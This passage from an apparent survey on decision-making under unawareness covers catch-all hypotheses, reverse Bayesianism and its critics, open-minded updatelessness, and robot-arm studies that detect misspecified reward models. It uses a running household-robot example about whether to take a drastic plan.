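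The reply succeeds against the claim that a catch-all can never have a reasonable probability. But the agent in de Canson's examples has relevant background knowledge, which an agent may not always have. Romanovskiy imagines a woman choosing a restaurant for a dinner date. If asked how likely she is to end up somewhere she hasn't thought of, she might have no idea and refuse every bet on it. The philosopher Patrick Maher has suggested that one can at least bet on whether the next theory in a field will be true. Romanovskiy doubts that anybody has a view about the seventh theory after the current ones. Romanovskiy also argues that nobody has shown that an agent must always include a catch-all.

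De Canson's defence is about belief and doesn't fill the second gap, the missing utilities. She could know that the book is probably neither a novel nor poetry without knowing whether she'll enjoy it. The rules that de Canson counts as orthodox also allow an agent to give the catch-all a probability of zero. If the robot did so, its first inkling of H3 would split the catch-all into two parts, each with a probability of zero. To avoid this, it would need to apply Cromwell's rule to the catch-all as well as to the hypotheses on its list.

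### Reasons to suspect that something is missing

Awareness of unawareness, the belief that there are relevant possibilities one hasn't conceived, is hard to represent formally. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) proved that standard models with one fixed set of states rule out unawareness altogether. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness*, found a further obstacle in models that do allow unawareness.

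In some models of games, each player may see only some of the ways the game could go. A player believes whatever holds in every course of play that she considers possible. Even if she has overlooked something, nothing is missing from the game as she sees it, so she can't believe that she is unaware of anything. She can believe that other players are unaware of something, because she may see possibilities that they overlook.

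Grant and Quiggin conclude that an agent has to infer by induction that there are possibilities she hasn't considered. Historical induction supports a statement if she has found it true in the past and never found it false. Everybody has come across possibilities they had never considered, so everybody has support for expecting more. Induction over individuals supports a statement if it is true of some people and false of none. When a firm is for sale and the owner has thought only of a lawsuit and the buyer only of an innovation, each can see that the other has missed something and infer that they themselves have probably missed something too. Grant and Quiggin then let players follow rules of thumb that exclude acts likely to have unforeseen consequences, and with such rules the firm isn't sold.

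The induction is convincing, but it shows only that something is missing. It gives no probability and doesn't indicate whether the missing thing is good or bad. It also depends on past surprises, and the robot has had none in years of carrying out plans A and B, so its own history gives it no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Evidence about other household robots would be more useful, especially robots that had tried plans like C.

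### A probability and a utility for the unknown

Karni and Vierø's *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014) presents a theory that quantifies both gaps. In their example, a patient chooses between an established drug and a new one. Each drug may succeed, fail, or have a consequence that she can't yet imagine, written *x*. A state specifies what each drug would do, so there are nine states. She can fully describe the four that don't contain *x*. In the other five, at least one drug produces *x*.

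Karni and Vierø prove that if her preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions, she chooses as if she had a probability for each of the nine states, a utility for each known consequence and a single utility for *x*. Suppose success has utility 1 for her and failure has utility 0. She thinks the established drug succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise fails, while the new one succeeds with probability 0.7, fails with probability 0.2 and produces something unforeseen with probability 0.1. If *u* is her utility for *x*, the established drug has expected utility 0.6 and the new one 0.7 + 0.1*u*, so she should take the new drug if *u* is above −1.

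Her choices reveal *u*, but an offer of something she can't imagine can only take effect if such a thing turns up. Suppose that, if it does, she is indifferent between certain failure and a gamble with a 1/3 chance of the new consequence and a 2/3 chance of success. Then *u*/3 + 2/3 = 0, so *u* is −2. This makes the new drug worth 0.5 to her, and she takes the established one.

Adding *x* to the list of consequences in a standard model would not work as well. She would have to rank an act that yields *x* for certain, and such an act is meaningless to her. With a fixed set of states, she also could not assign a probability to making a discovery or change it afterwards.

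Karni and Vierø also describe how an onlooker could detect that a person is aware of her own unawareness. The patient would rather bet on the new drug succeeding than on the established one succeeding, yet she takes the established one. These choices would be inconsistent if she thought success and failure were the only possibilities, but they make sense if she fears the new drug may do something else.

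Karni and Vierø interpret *u* as expressing her attitude to the unknown, such as fear or excitement. It need not reflect any information about what she is likely to meet. Two patients with the same medical knowledge could have utilities of −2 and 0.5, and both would be consistent under the theory.

Karni and Vierø's theory also allows the probability of further discoveries to fall, rise or stay the same after a discovery. Explorers who found new parts of the Earth had fewer left to find, so their sense of ignorance could shrink. The discovery of atoms or of the structure of DNA raised new questions and could make people think they knew less than they had supposed. The theory does keep fixed the ratios between the probabilities of states the agent could already describe, a rule known as reverse Bayesianism.

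The patient makes one choice and at most one discovery. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø 2021) extends the approach to many periods, in which discoveries may come at any time and several at once. Unlike a standard Bayesian, Vierø's decision-maker can't decide in advance what she will do in every situation she might reach, because she may later discover consequences that she can't describe now, and she doesn't know how much she will like them. She plans using her best current estimate of her later utilities. To keep this manageable, Vierø assumes that the decision-maker treats different unknown consequences as if they were one.

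The decision-maker's plans are consistent as she looks ahead, but she may abandon them after a discovery, while still thinking they were right given what she knew. Vierø applies the model to an investor who may encounter kinds of business outcome that nobody has seen before, and finds that asset prices fluctuate more than they would without such discoveries. The model covers only unknown consequences, and the decision-maker knows all her available actions from the start.

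### Estimating the chance of something new

Karni and Vierø's probabilities are personal, but a record of past discoveries can provide some evidence for them. Suppose a naturalist has caught 100 insects belonging to 30 species and has seen 10 of those species only once. In 1953, I. J. Good published an estimate, which he credited to Alan Turing, of the probability that the next insect belongs to a new species. It is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of insects caught, or 10/100 = 0.10.

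To see why, suppose the naturalist sets aside one of the 100 insects at random and treats it as the next catch. It would be new compared with the other 99 only if it were the sole member of its species, which is true of 10 of the 100. She can therefore estimate the chance of catching a new species without describing any of the species she hasn't seen.

*Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2022) shows how such estimates can represent a person's own beliefs. The person can't list the kinds of object she will meet, but she can describe patterns, such as "the third object is of the same kind as the first, and the second is different". Schipper studies beliefs in which a pattern's probability depends only on the sizes of its groups of matching objects, so this pattern is as probable as the one in which the first two objects match and the third differs.

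In the main version of the model, if she has seen *k* kinds in *T* draws, the probability that the next object is of a new kind is

$$P(\text{new}) = \frac{\alpha k + \theta}{T + \theta}$$

where α is at least 0 and less than 1, and θ is greater than −α. A higher θ means that she expected more novelty from the start, and a higher α means that each new kind makes her expect more of them. Schipper describes an equivalent urn. It starts with a black ball of weight θ, which stands for novelty. Whenever she draws black, she returns it with extra black weight of α and a ball of a new colour with weight 1 − α. Whenever she draws a colour, she returns it with another ball of that colour.

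If α is 0 and θ is 1, this is a rule that Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838. For the naturalist it gives 1/101, or about 0.01, because it doesn't depend on how many species she has found. With α at 0.3 and θ still 1, it gives (9 + 1)/101, or about 0.10, which is almost exactly the Good–Turing estimate. So the same record can lead to probabilities that differ by a factor of ten, depending on what she believed beforehand. Schipper shows how to work out α and θ from a person's choices, but we can't tell from those choices which values are accurate.

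These estimates also assume that each draw is made in much the same way. If the naturalist has caught all her insects in one meadow, she can infer little from them about the insects in a rainforest.

### The robot with a reserve

Suppose the robot gives probability *e* to a catch-all hypothesis and divides the rest equally between H1 and H2. Under the catch-all, as under H3, plan C is worth −50 and plan B is worth 6. Plan C's expected value then exceeds plan B's by 4(1 − *e*) − 56*e*, so the robot switches to plan B once *e* exceeds 4/60, or 1/15. If *e* is 0.1, plan C is worth 4.45 and plan B 6.45. The robot chooses the cautious plan while still fully maximizing, without having thought of H3.

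This is the same as H3's threshold because the catch-all has the same payoffs. The robot can't describe what might go wrong, so it has no basis for the −50. If plan C were worse than plan B by *L* under the catch-all, the threshold would be 4/(4 + *L*), which is one half if *L* is 4 and about one in 250 if *L* is 1,000. If the unknown is as likely to be wonderful as terrible, *L* may be zero or negative, and no amount of reserved probability would make the robot switch.

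The calculation also assumes that the robot knows which plan could lead to the unforeseen consequence. In Karni and Vierø's terms, plan C leads to *x* with probability *e*, while plan B always leads to something familiar. Suppose the robot instead thinks that each plan has a 0.10 chance of an unforeseen consequence, perhaps from a Good–Turing estimate based on its ordinary jobs. Then the utility of *x* cancels out, and plan C's expected utility is higher by 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 even if *x* is worth minus a million. If *x* is worth −50 and plan B has a 0.10 chance of producing it, the robot switches to plan B only if plan C's chance is above 0.16. The robot can't estimate plan C's chance from its record of ordinary jobs, since it has never carried out a plan like C.

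Evidence does not settle the matter either, because the catch-all has no likelihood: it does not specify how probable any observation is. Suppose the robot starts with a reserve of 0.05, tries plan B and observes a reward of 6, which rules out H1. With only H2 and the catch-all left, it should choose plan B if the catch-all's probability is above 3/59 (about 0.051). If the catch-all made a reward of 6 certain, its probability would rise to 0.095, and the robot should choose plan B. If the catch-all gave that reward a probability of only 0.2, its probability would fall to 0.021, and the robot should choose plan C.

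A designer could supply the missing figures. She might know that drastic plans have more unforeseen consequences than ordinary ones, and that these are usually bad, without knowing anything about the clutter. As Armstrong argued, the robot could then act on this knowledge by ordinary maximization. But if the reserve and the loss are fixed, a high enough score under the other hypotheses can outweigh them. With a reserve of 0.1, a fourth plan that scored 13 on average under H1 and H2 and −50 under the catch-all would have an expected reward of 6.7, higher than plan B's 6.45. A robot that searched hard enough to find such a plan would carry it out, unless the designer had also made the reserve or the loss grow with the score.

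## Reverse Bayesianism: revising beliefs when a new possibility appears

Suppose the household robot finds a box of old letters while tidying and thinks of H3 for the first time. It now needs a probability for H3, but its probabilities for H1 and H2 already add up to 1.

### Why Bayes' rule cannot make room for H3

Evidence can only move probability between H1 and H2. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson split Bayesian updating into two requirements. Someone who learns that a proposition is true must become certain of it, and she must keep her probabilities conditional on it unchanged. Richard Jeffrey's extension to uncertain evidence drops the first requirement and keeps the second. Both versions assume she had already given the proposition a probability, so neither applies to a proposition she has only just thought of.

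The second requirement is still useful in reverse. If the robot added H3 and later ruled it out, it should presumably return to where it started, with 1/2 each for H1 and H2. It will do so if H1 and H2 each gave up the same fraction of their probability when H3 arrived. In general, if P is the old probability and P′ the new one, then for any two old possibilities *E* and *F* with positive probability,

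$$\frac{P'(E)}{P'(F)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(F)}$$

This rule, called reverse Bayesianism, underlies the theory of the patient and her unforeseen side effect. The philosopher Richard Bradley has defended much the same rule. He argues that finding her categories too coarse does not by itself give a person reason to change her opinions about the categories themselves.

### States built from acts and consequences

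Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, derive the rule from assumptions about choice. They build the states from the acts a person thinks she can choose and the consequences she thinks are possible, rather than taking a list of states as given. With *m* acts and *n* consequences there are *n* to the power *m* states, so in the patient's case, two drugs that may each succeed or fail give four states.

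A person can then make three kinds of discovery.

| Discovery | Historical example | The patient's case | Effect on her four states |
|---|---|---|---|
| New consequence | Syphilis, for Europeans after the voyages to America | Either drug may cause a rash | Five new states join them, making nine |
| New act | The invention of option trading | A third drug exists | Each splits in two, making eight |
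| New link between a known act and a known consequence | Stagnant water and yellow fever | The established drug, which she thought infallible, may fail | Two that had probability zero become possible |

French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and about yellow fever, but had not considered that one could lead to the other.

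Karni and Vierø regard only new acts and new consequences as a genuine growth of awareness. Someone who discovers a new link between an act and a consequence could already have described the corresponding state and believed it impossible. Cromwell's rule is meant to prevent such zero priors, because Bayes' rule can never raise them. The theory departs from Bayes' rule here by allowing a probability of zero to become positive.

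### The consistency assumptions and what follows from them

At every stage of awareness, the person is assumed to satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility. Further assumptions connect her preferences at one stage to those at the next. Her ranking of lotteries with known chances over familiar consequences doesn't change. If two options have the same result in every newly discovered state, she ranks them as she did when she considered only the old states. If new acts split the old states into finer ones, her ranking of two options that differ only in two old states carries over to options that differ in the same way in the finer states into which those two have split.

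The proof for a new consequence is short. Take two options that agree in all the new states. Those states add the same amount to both expected utilities, so the comparison depends only on the old states. By the second assumption, the new probabilities of the old states must rank all such options exactly as the old probabilities did. This is possible only if the new probabilities are proportional to the old ones:

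$$P'(s) = (1 - \delta)\,P(s)$$

Here *s* is any of the old states and δ is the total probability of the new states. The same argument works for a new link. When the person discovers a new act, she needs no δ, because the finer states split the probability of the old state they came from. In all three cases the familiar consequences keep their utilities.

Reverse Bayesianism depends mostly on the assumption about new states, which requires that a discovery leave her comparisons among the old states unchanged. The main objections to the theory are objections to this assumption. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, mention a different criticism, by Christopher Chambers and Takashi Hayashi, that after a new consequence is discovered, the theory makes no unique prediction about choices among the acts a person can really take. Much of the theory's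 content concerns hypothetical bets.

### The robot after it discovers H3

H3 is a new possibility beside H1 and H2, so the robot gives it some weight δ and divides the rest equally. Because H3 is itself a reward function, it comes with a value for each plan. (How an agent could extend its reward to a concept it has only just acquired is a separate problem.)

| Weight on H3 | H1 and H2, each | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Choice |
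|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 10.5 | C |
| 0.05 | 0.475 | 5 | 6.475 | 7.475 | C |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 5 | 6.45 | 4.45 | B |

A weight of 0.1 makes the robot choose plan B, as a catch-all of that size with the same payoffs did. With a weight of 0.05, the robot clears out the clutter even though it is aware that the clutter may be irreplaceable. Both rows satisfy reverse Bayesianism, because H1 and H2 remain equally probable in each.

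Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory does not determine the probability of the new states. They reply that ordinary Bayesianism has a similar gap, since it does not determine the prior. Bayes' rule derives the probabilities after the evidence from the prior, while reverse Bayesianism derives the probabilities before a discovery from those after it. This is a fair defence of the theory as an account of consistency, but it is less help to the robot, which has its old probabilities and needs the new ones.

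Chakravarty and colleagues narrow the gap by assuming act independence, which means that the outcome of one act is probabilistically independent of the outcome of any other. Suppose the patient thinks the established drug has a 0.6 chance of success and then reads that the new drug causes a rash in one patient in ten. Reverse Bayesianism takes a tenth of the probability of each of her four original states, but it doesn't determine how to divide that total of 0.1 between "rash, and the established drug would have worked" and "rash, and the established drug would have failed". With act independence, they get 0.06 and 0.04.

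The assumption fits some pairs of acts but not others. Whether fracking for gas pollutes groundwater is probably unrelated to whether imported liquefied gas catches fire. But the risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex both depend on how common the virus is. When risks are related like this, the person also needs to know the correlation. All of these results also assume that she learns how probable the new consequence is when she discovers it. The patient does, because the report of the side effect includes its frequency, but a robot that has merely thought of H3 has no such figure.

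### Discoveries that are evidence about the old possibilities

Steele and Stefánsson accept reverse Bayesianism in the settings its defenders had in mind, such as a list of mutually exclusive theories. They deny that it is a general requirement of rationality, because thinking of a new possibility can change how well the old ones explain what one already knows.

In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. This had not occurred to you, and an affair now seems less likely relative to a warm friendship. To put numbers on it, suppose you first gave an affair a probability of 0.8 and a friendship 0.2. Afterwards you give an affair 0.4, a friendship with a party 0.5, and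 a friendship without one 0.1. The odds of an affair against a friendship have fallen from 4:1 to 2:3, which breaks the rule even though you have done nothing irrational.

A defender could answer that "friendship" used to mean a friendship without a party, since you had not thought of any other kind. On that reading the odds are 0.4 to 0.1, still 4 to 1. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc, because you take yourself to have been asking the same question all along, whether the two are lovers or friends. Also, if a discovery could always change which propositions the old words express, the rule would no longer constrain anything.

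Their second main example involves refinement, where the old possibilities split and none has to give up probability to a new one. You are wondering whether tonight's film is a thriller or a comedy, and whether it is in French or German. You then realize that the difficulty of the language matters too. The cinema's owner is rather simple-minded, so you expect easy language, which you associate with thrillers. With invented numbers, if the language is easy with probability 0.8, and the probability of a thriller is 0.7 given easy language and 0.3 given difficult language, then the overall probability of a thriller rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

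One reply is that you already knew about the owner and should have expected a thriller from the start, so you are only correcting careless reasoning. But you could not have drawn the inference without the idea of language difficulty, which connects the owner to the genre. Another reply is that the episode has two steps. First your awareness grows in a way that follows the rule, and then you change your mind in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens at the second step to justify a change of mind. This seems right when an idea simply occurs to someone, but less so when it comes with new information.

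They also consider a weaker rule, under which only the probabilities conditional on the old possibilities must stay the same. In the surprise party example, your probabilities given "no party" must then stay the same, and in the numbers above they do. But in the cinema example, the old possibilities still cover everything, so the weaker rule also forbids the move from 0.5 to 0.62. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether the weaker rule holds for expansion. They keep reverse Bayesianism only for pairs of old possibilities to which the discovery is irrelevant as evidence.

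### Two cases with the same structure and different answers

If the rule holds only when a discovery is irrelevant, people need a way to tell which discoveries are irrelevant. Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, argues that they cannot tell this from the probabilities.

In her first case, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. You hear someone singing in the shower and give Bob and the landlord a probability of 0.5 each. Then you realize there may be another tenant. "The singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" both had probability 0.5, so if all the old ratios must be preserved, they must remain equally probable, and the other tenant gets probability 0. Restricting the rule to mutually exclusive propositions doesn't help, because the landlord must then remain as probable as Bob and also as probable as "a tenant",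 which again gives the other tenant probability 0.

An earlier version of Steele and Stefánsson's restriction does help. It applies the rule to two old propositions if both are incompatible with the new possibility, or if the ratio of their probabilities would be the same given the new possibility. The landlord and Bob must then remain equally probable, while "a tenant" may become more probable relative to the landlord.

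In Mahtani's second case, you are about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side of such coins always shows a lion. You then learn that some show Stonehenge instead. The same restriction requires heads and the lion to remain equally probable, so heads becomes less probable than tails, which is absurd for a fair coin.

| | The singer in the shower | The coin |
|---|---|---|
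| Before | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 |
| New possibility | Another tenant | Stonehenge |
| Sensible revision if the new possibility gets 0.2 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |
| Ratio that survives | Landlord to Bob | Heads to tails |

The two cases have the same logical form and the same starting numbers, so no rule that depends only on these can get both right. Mahtani thinks the cases differ because you had attitudes to the new possibilities before you thought of them. Learning of a second tenant hardly surprises you if you are visiting what looks like shared accommodation for the first time, but astonishes you if you have stayed in the flat many times and your hosts tell you everything. She thinks that only a difference in your earlier dispositions can explain why your surprise differs, and that those dispositions also determine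 how your probabilities should change.

This is plausible for people, who know a great deal that they aren't thinking about. Mahtani makes no claim about radically new concepts, and an artificial agent may lack the relevant dispositions altogether. The cases also differ in why the original probabilities were equal. Heads and tails were equally likely because the coin is fair, which has nothing to do with the engraving. Bob and the landlord were equally likely because you were counting people, and now there is another person to count. An agent that stores 0.5 and 0.5 without the reasons can't tell which ratio to keep.

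The robot faces this ambiguity because H2 and H3 agree that plan A is worth 5 and plan B is worth 6, so it might see H3 as a special case of what it used to call H2. With a weight of 0.1 on H3, it would then hold H1 at 0.5 and H2 at 0.4 instead of 0.45 each. Plan C would be worth 4.6 instead of 4.45, and plan B 6.5 instead of 6.45, so it would choose plan B either way. However the robot divides the remaining probability between H1 and H2, it gives up plan C at a weight on H3 between about 0.05 and 0.08. For this choice, the dispute over the old ratios matters much less than the size of the new weight, which reverse Bayesianism does not determine. The ratios would matter more if different plans were best under H1 and H2.

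### Evidence that arrives with the discovery

People often learn of a possibility and get evidence about it at the same time. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) proposes a rule for this case, called extended Bayesianism. The person first extends her old probabilities to the finer possibilities, then conditions on the evidence as usual.

In his example, a patient's symptoms point to disease A with probability 1/2, and to B or C with probability 1/4 each. The doctor then tells the patient that C has two variants and that tests rule out the second. The patient had no probability for the second variant, so he can't condition on its absence. But he can divide C's 1/4 between the variants, say 1/8 each, and then remove the second. The remaining probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 rescale to 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

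The split need not be equal. If he had given the excluded variant 3/16 and the other 1/16, he would have ended with 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13. In both versions A stays twice as probable as B, because the evidence contradicts no part of either, and C becomes less probable relative to both. Piermont's rule permits only changes of this kind here. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case of this rule in which the person becomes aware of something and rules nothing out.

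The rule constrains beliefs least when the new distinction divides every old possibility. If you learned for certain that tonight's film had easy language, extended Bayesianism would allow any probability for "thriller" above zero and up to 1, because you never had a view on how language and genre go together. Piermont thinks this is right, and compares such discoveries to paradigm shifts. But Steele and Stefánsson's cinema-goer only comes to expect that the language is easy, and in that case Piermont's rule reduces to reverse Bayesianism and keeps "thriller" at 0.5. Piermont grants that becoming aware of something can be informative in itself. For example, a card player who thinks his opponent is behaving irrationally may change his mind on hearing that the game has two sets of rules, without hearing what the other set is.

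Karni and Vierø, with Quitzé Valenzuela-Stookey, have also relaxed their theory so that a discovery may show that some old states are impossible. The rule then applies only to the remaining states. This handles discoveries that refute an old hypothesis, but not the surprise party, which makes an affair less likely but still possible.

### Laboratory tests

In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2020), Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues tested whether people follow the rule of that name. They ran two experiments in which something happened that the participants had not foreseen. They registered both in advance, which limits the scope for choosing a convenient analysis afterwards. The participants did not systematically depart from the rule. They also did not seem to expect an unknown event when they had no reasonable way to foresee one.

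The study has since appeared in a journal as *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), with a more qualified conclusion. Becker and colleagues still find no systematic deviation from reverse Bayesianism when the changed world contains elements of the old one. But when a change of regime is possible, participants eventually discard their model of the old world and adopt a completely different view.

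Finding no systematic deviation is weaker evidence than finding a precise match, since individual errors in both directions can cancel out. The experiments also don't directly address the philosophers' dispute, which is about how people should revise their beliefs. Still, the results fit the restricted version of the rule rather well. People carry their old ratios over when the surprise leaves the old relationships intact, and stop doing so when it casts doubt on them. The finding that participants did not expect the unforeseeable also suggests that many people start out like the robot, with no probability set aside for possibilities they haven't thought of.

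### An agent that committed itself too early

An agent may revise its beliefs after a discovery but have already committed not to act on the revised beliefs. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) examine this problem for updateless agents, which choose the policy that looks best by their initial probabilities and follow it whatever they observe. Such commitments can benefit an agent when others can predict them.

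Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each may swerve or dare. Alice's opponent moves first, but he predicts her policy perfectly. She gets 0 if he swerves and she dares, −1 if he dares and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. If her policy is to swerve whenever he dares, he will dare, and she gets −1. If her policy is to dare no matter what, he will foresee this and swerve, and she gets 0. So she commits to daring.

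Alice has not conceived of a "crazy" opponent, who dares no matter what he predicts. She thinks of this possibility only after she sees her opponent dare, which her model had ruled out. If *p* is the probability she should have initially given to a crazy opponent, the expected payoff of her policy was −10*p*, compared with −1 for a policy of swerving. She should therefore have planned to swerve if *p* is above 1/10. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't help her determine *p*, because she had only one hypothesis about her opponent and so had no ratio of probabilities to preserve.

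A closed-minded Alice ignores the discovery, keeps her commitment and crashes. An open-minded Alice works out which prior she should have had at the start, given what she can now conceive of, and switches to the policy that is best under that prior. If she thinks she should have given each of the two types of opponent probability 1/2, daring had an expected payoff of −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves.

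But an ordinary opponent who predicts this can exploit it. He dares so that she will think of crazy opponents, and she gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have got by ignoring that possibility. Like the contractors who mention high costs to a buyer, he gains by making someone aware of a possibility.

Macé and colleagues also define an agent that is open-minded except where that would expose it to exploitation. In this game, such an agent always dares, which is worth −5 if *p* is 1/2. They conclude that an agent can't in general both follow the best policy under its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation, and they prefer following the best policy. That is clearly right in Alice's case, since the protection lowers her average payoff by 4. It would be less clear if opponents found a closed-minded policy easier to predict, because her commitment would then deter them more effectively.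 Macé and colleagues list this among the reasons an open-minded agent might close its mind. They worry that advanced AI systems may rush to commit before their rivals do, and so choose their policies when they have thought of the fewest possibilities.

Even an agent that has made no commitment benefits from asking what its original prior should have been. Suppose the robot tried plan B before it thought of H3, saw a reward of 6, and so ruled out H1. If it now gives H3 a probability of 0.04 and H2 the rest, plan C is worth 0.96 × 9 − 0.04 × 50 = 6.64, which is more than plan B's 6. But if it decides that it should have started with 0.04 for H3 and 0.48 each for H1 and H2, then ruling out H1 raises the probability of H3 too, to 0.04/0.52, or about 0.077. Plan C is then worth about 4.5, which is less than plan B's 6, so the robot keeps the clutter.

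A visitor who wants the robot to leave everything alone could also exploit its openness by suggesting one terrible possibility after another. Reverse Bayesianism sets no upper limit on the weight each suggestion receives.

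## Enlarging an artificial agent's model

The household robot thought of H3 only because it came across a box of old letters. A designer who doesn't want to depend on such luck has to make the robot able to notice that none of its hypotheses fits, obtain one that does, and work out how much the newly recognized things matter. Researchers have mostly studied these abilities separately.

### Noticing that no hypothesis explains a correction

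*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that carries a cup near a person. The arm scores each path by a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties such as the cup's distance from the table. When the person pushes the arm, it adjusts the weights to suit the push and plans a new path. Suppose the arm has no feature for distance from people, and she pushes it away from her body. If her push also lowers the cup a little, the arm infers that she wants the cup closer to the table. Keeping a probability for every weighting doesn't prevent this mistake, because Bayes' rule only compares the weightings with one another, as with the two biased coins.

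Bobu and colleagues add a measure of fit. Let $C_\theta(u)$ be the cost of the behaviour *u* under the weighting θ. They assume that a person is more likely to do things that cost less by her own weighting:

$$P(u \mid \theta, \beta) \propto e^{-\beta\, C_\theta(u)}$$

If β is high, she almost always does the cheapest thing. If β is 0, she acts at random. Designers usually fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues treat it as unknown and have the robot update its beliefs about θ and β together:

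$$b'(\theta,\beta) \propto P(u \mid \theta,\beta)\; b(\theta,\beta)$$

When some weighting explains the person's behaviour, probability concentrates on that weighting and on high values of β. When none does, probability shifts to low values of β, where all weightings predict her behaviour about equally well, so the probabilities of the weightings hardly change.

The household robot could use the same rule with rewards in place of costs. Suppose the owner, whose true reward is H3, chooses plan B from the three plans on three occasions. With β fixed at 1, each choice has a probability of 0.007 under H1 and 0.047 under H2. Both probabilities are low, but the second is about seven times the first, so after three choices the robot is 99.7 percent sure of H2. If the robot had started with equal probabilities on β = 0 and β = 1, it would still give H2 a probability of 0.50 after these choices. It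 would also be 99.9 percent sure that β is 0, which is a clear sign that something is wrong with its model.

### Studies with a robot arm

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) reports the fullest tests of this idea. Twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for the efficiency of the movement and for distance from the table and the laptop. When the task was to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weighting, with a high β, from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When people had to keep the cup away from their own body, for which the robot had no feature, it spread its probability almost evenly over all the weightings, at the lowest values of β.

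A robot that has to respond to a push during a movement has no time for the full calculation. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β by comparing the push *u* with the smallest push *u*\* that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

Here *k* is the number of dimensions of the push and λ measures how much people dislike effort. Suppose *k* = 7, λ = 1, and someone pushes with a force of 3. If she pushes almost straight down, so that a force of 2.9 would have lowered the cup just as far, the estimate is 5.9. If she pushes mostly sideways, so that a force of 1 would have been enough, the estimate is 0.44, and she probably wasn't trying to lower the cup.

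From this estimate and the change in the features, ΔΦ, the robot works out a probability *p* that its known features explain the push. It then changes its weights by

$$\hat\theta' = \hat\theta - \alpha\, p\, \Delta\Phi$$

where α sets the size of the steps. At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary learning rule, and at *p* = 0 the robot ignores the push. To find out how β̂ relates to *p*, Bobu and colleagues recorded single pushes from twelve more people whom they had told what to correct. The estimates were significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature.

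In the main experiment, another twelve people corrected a robot that carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot lacked the feature they were correcting. On those tasks, the robot that estimated β came significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that learned equally from every push, and its weights changed less along the way. On the other tasks there was no significant difference. Participants also noticed fewer unwanted changes with the new method, but they did not rate it higher on completing the task or on understanding what they wanted. That makes sense, because a robot that ignores a correction avoids learning the wrong thing but still doesn't learn what the person wanted.

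These were small studies of one simple kind of task. The participants in the main experiment were between 18 and 30, ten of the twelve had a technical background, and the experimenters told them which behaviour to teach.

### Why a good fit can mislead, and a bad one too

Bobu and colleagues found a case in which the robot did not detect the gap in its model. The cup's start and end points were the same as before, but the participants started in a different position, and some who kept the cup away from their bodies now also kept it away from the laptop. From such a demonstration the robot inferred, with a high β, that the person cared about the laptop.

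They regard this as a fundamental difficulty. The richer the hypothesis space, the more likely it is that some hypothesis in it explains any given input, and only plentiful and varied input can show that such a hypothesis is wrong. The household robot's input lacks variety. It has years of evidence about plans A and B, and any hypothesis that values those two plans correctly will fit all of it.

The method also can't distinguish a missing hypothesis from a wrong model of the person. When the task was to keep the cup close to the table, the best path by the robot's measure was to drop the cup to table height at once and move it along just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually. The robot's model included the right feature, but a single demonstration left the right weighting uncertain, and it took all twelve to identify it. Without them, a designer might have looked for a missing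 feature when the problem was the assumption about how people move.

Estimating β reduces how much a robot learns, but not how hard it optimizes. The arm still plans the path with the lowest cost under its current weights, and *p* affects only how far those weights move. The household robot that fixed β at 1 and the one that learned it both choose plan C. The first values C at 9.0 and B at 6.0, and the second values C at 10.5 and B at 6.5. The slower learning rate of Grünwald and van Ommen also did not change how the act is chosen.

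A low β can still be a useful warning. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with a person could stop and ask when β is low for every weighting. They suggest that a robot assisting someone close by may be right to dismiss corrections it can't explain and carry on with its task. That is reasonable for a cup held at a harmless height, but it would be a bad rule for the household robot, which would treat its owner's repeated choice of plan B as noise.

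### Learning a missing feature from a person

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu and Tomlin, 2020), a robot that knows its reward is missing a feature asks a person to teach it that feature directly. The person moves the robot's arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for instance from right beside her body to the far end of the table. The robot learns the feature from its raw measurements during the movement and adds it to its reward. The robot could instead ask for demonstrations of the whole task and fit a new reward to its raw measurements of the scene, but a whole demonstration reflects everything the person cares about at once, so it gives little information about the missing feature.

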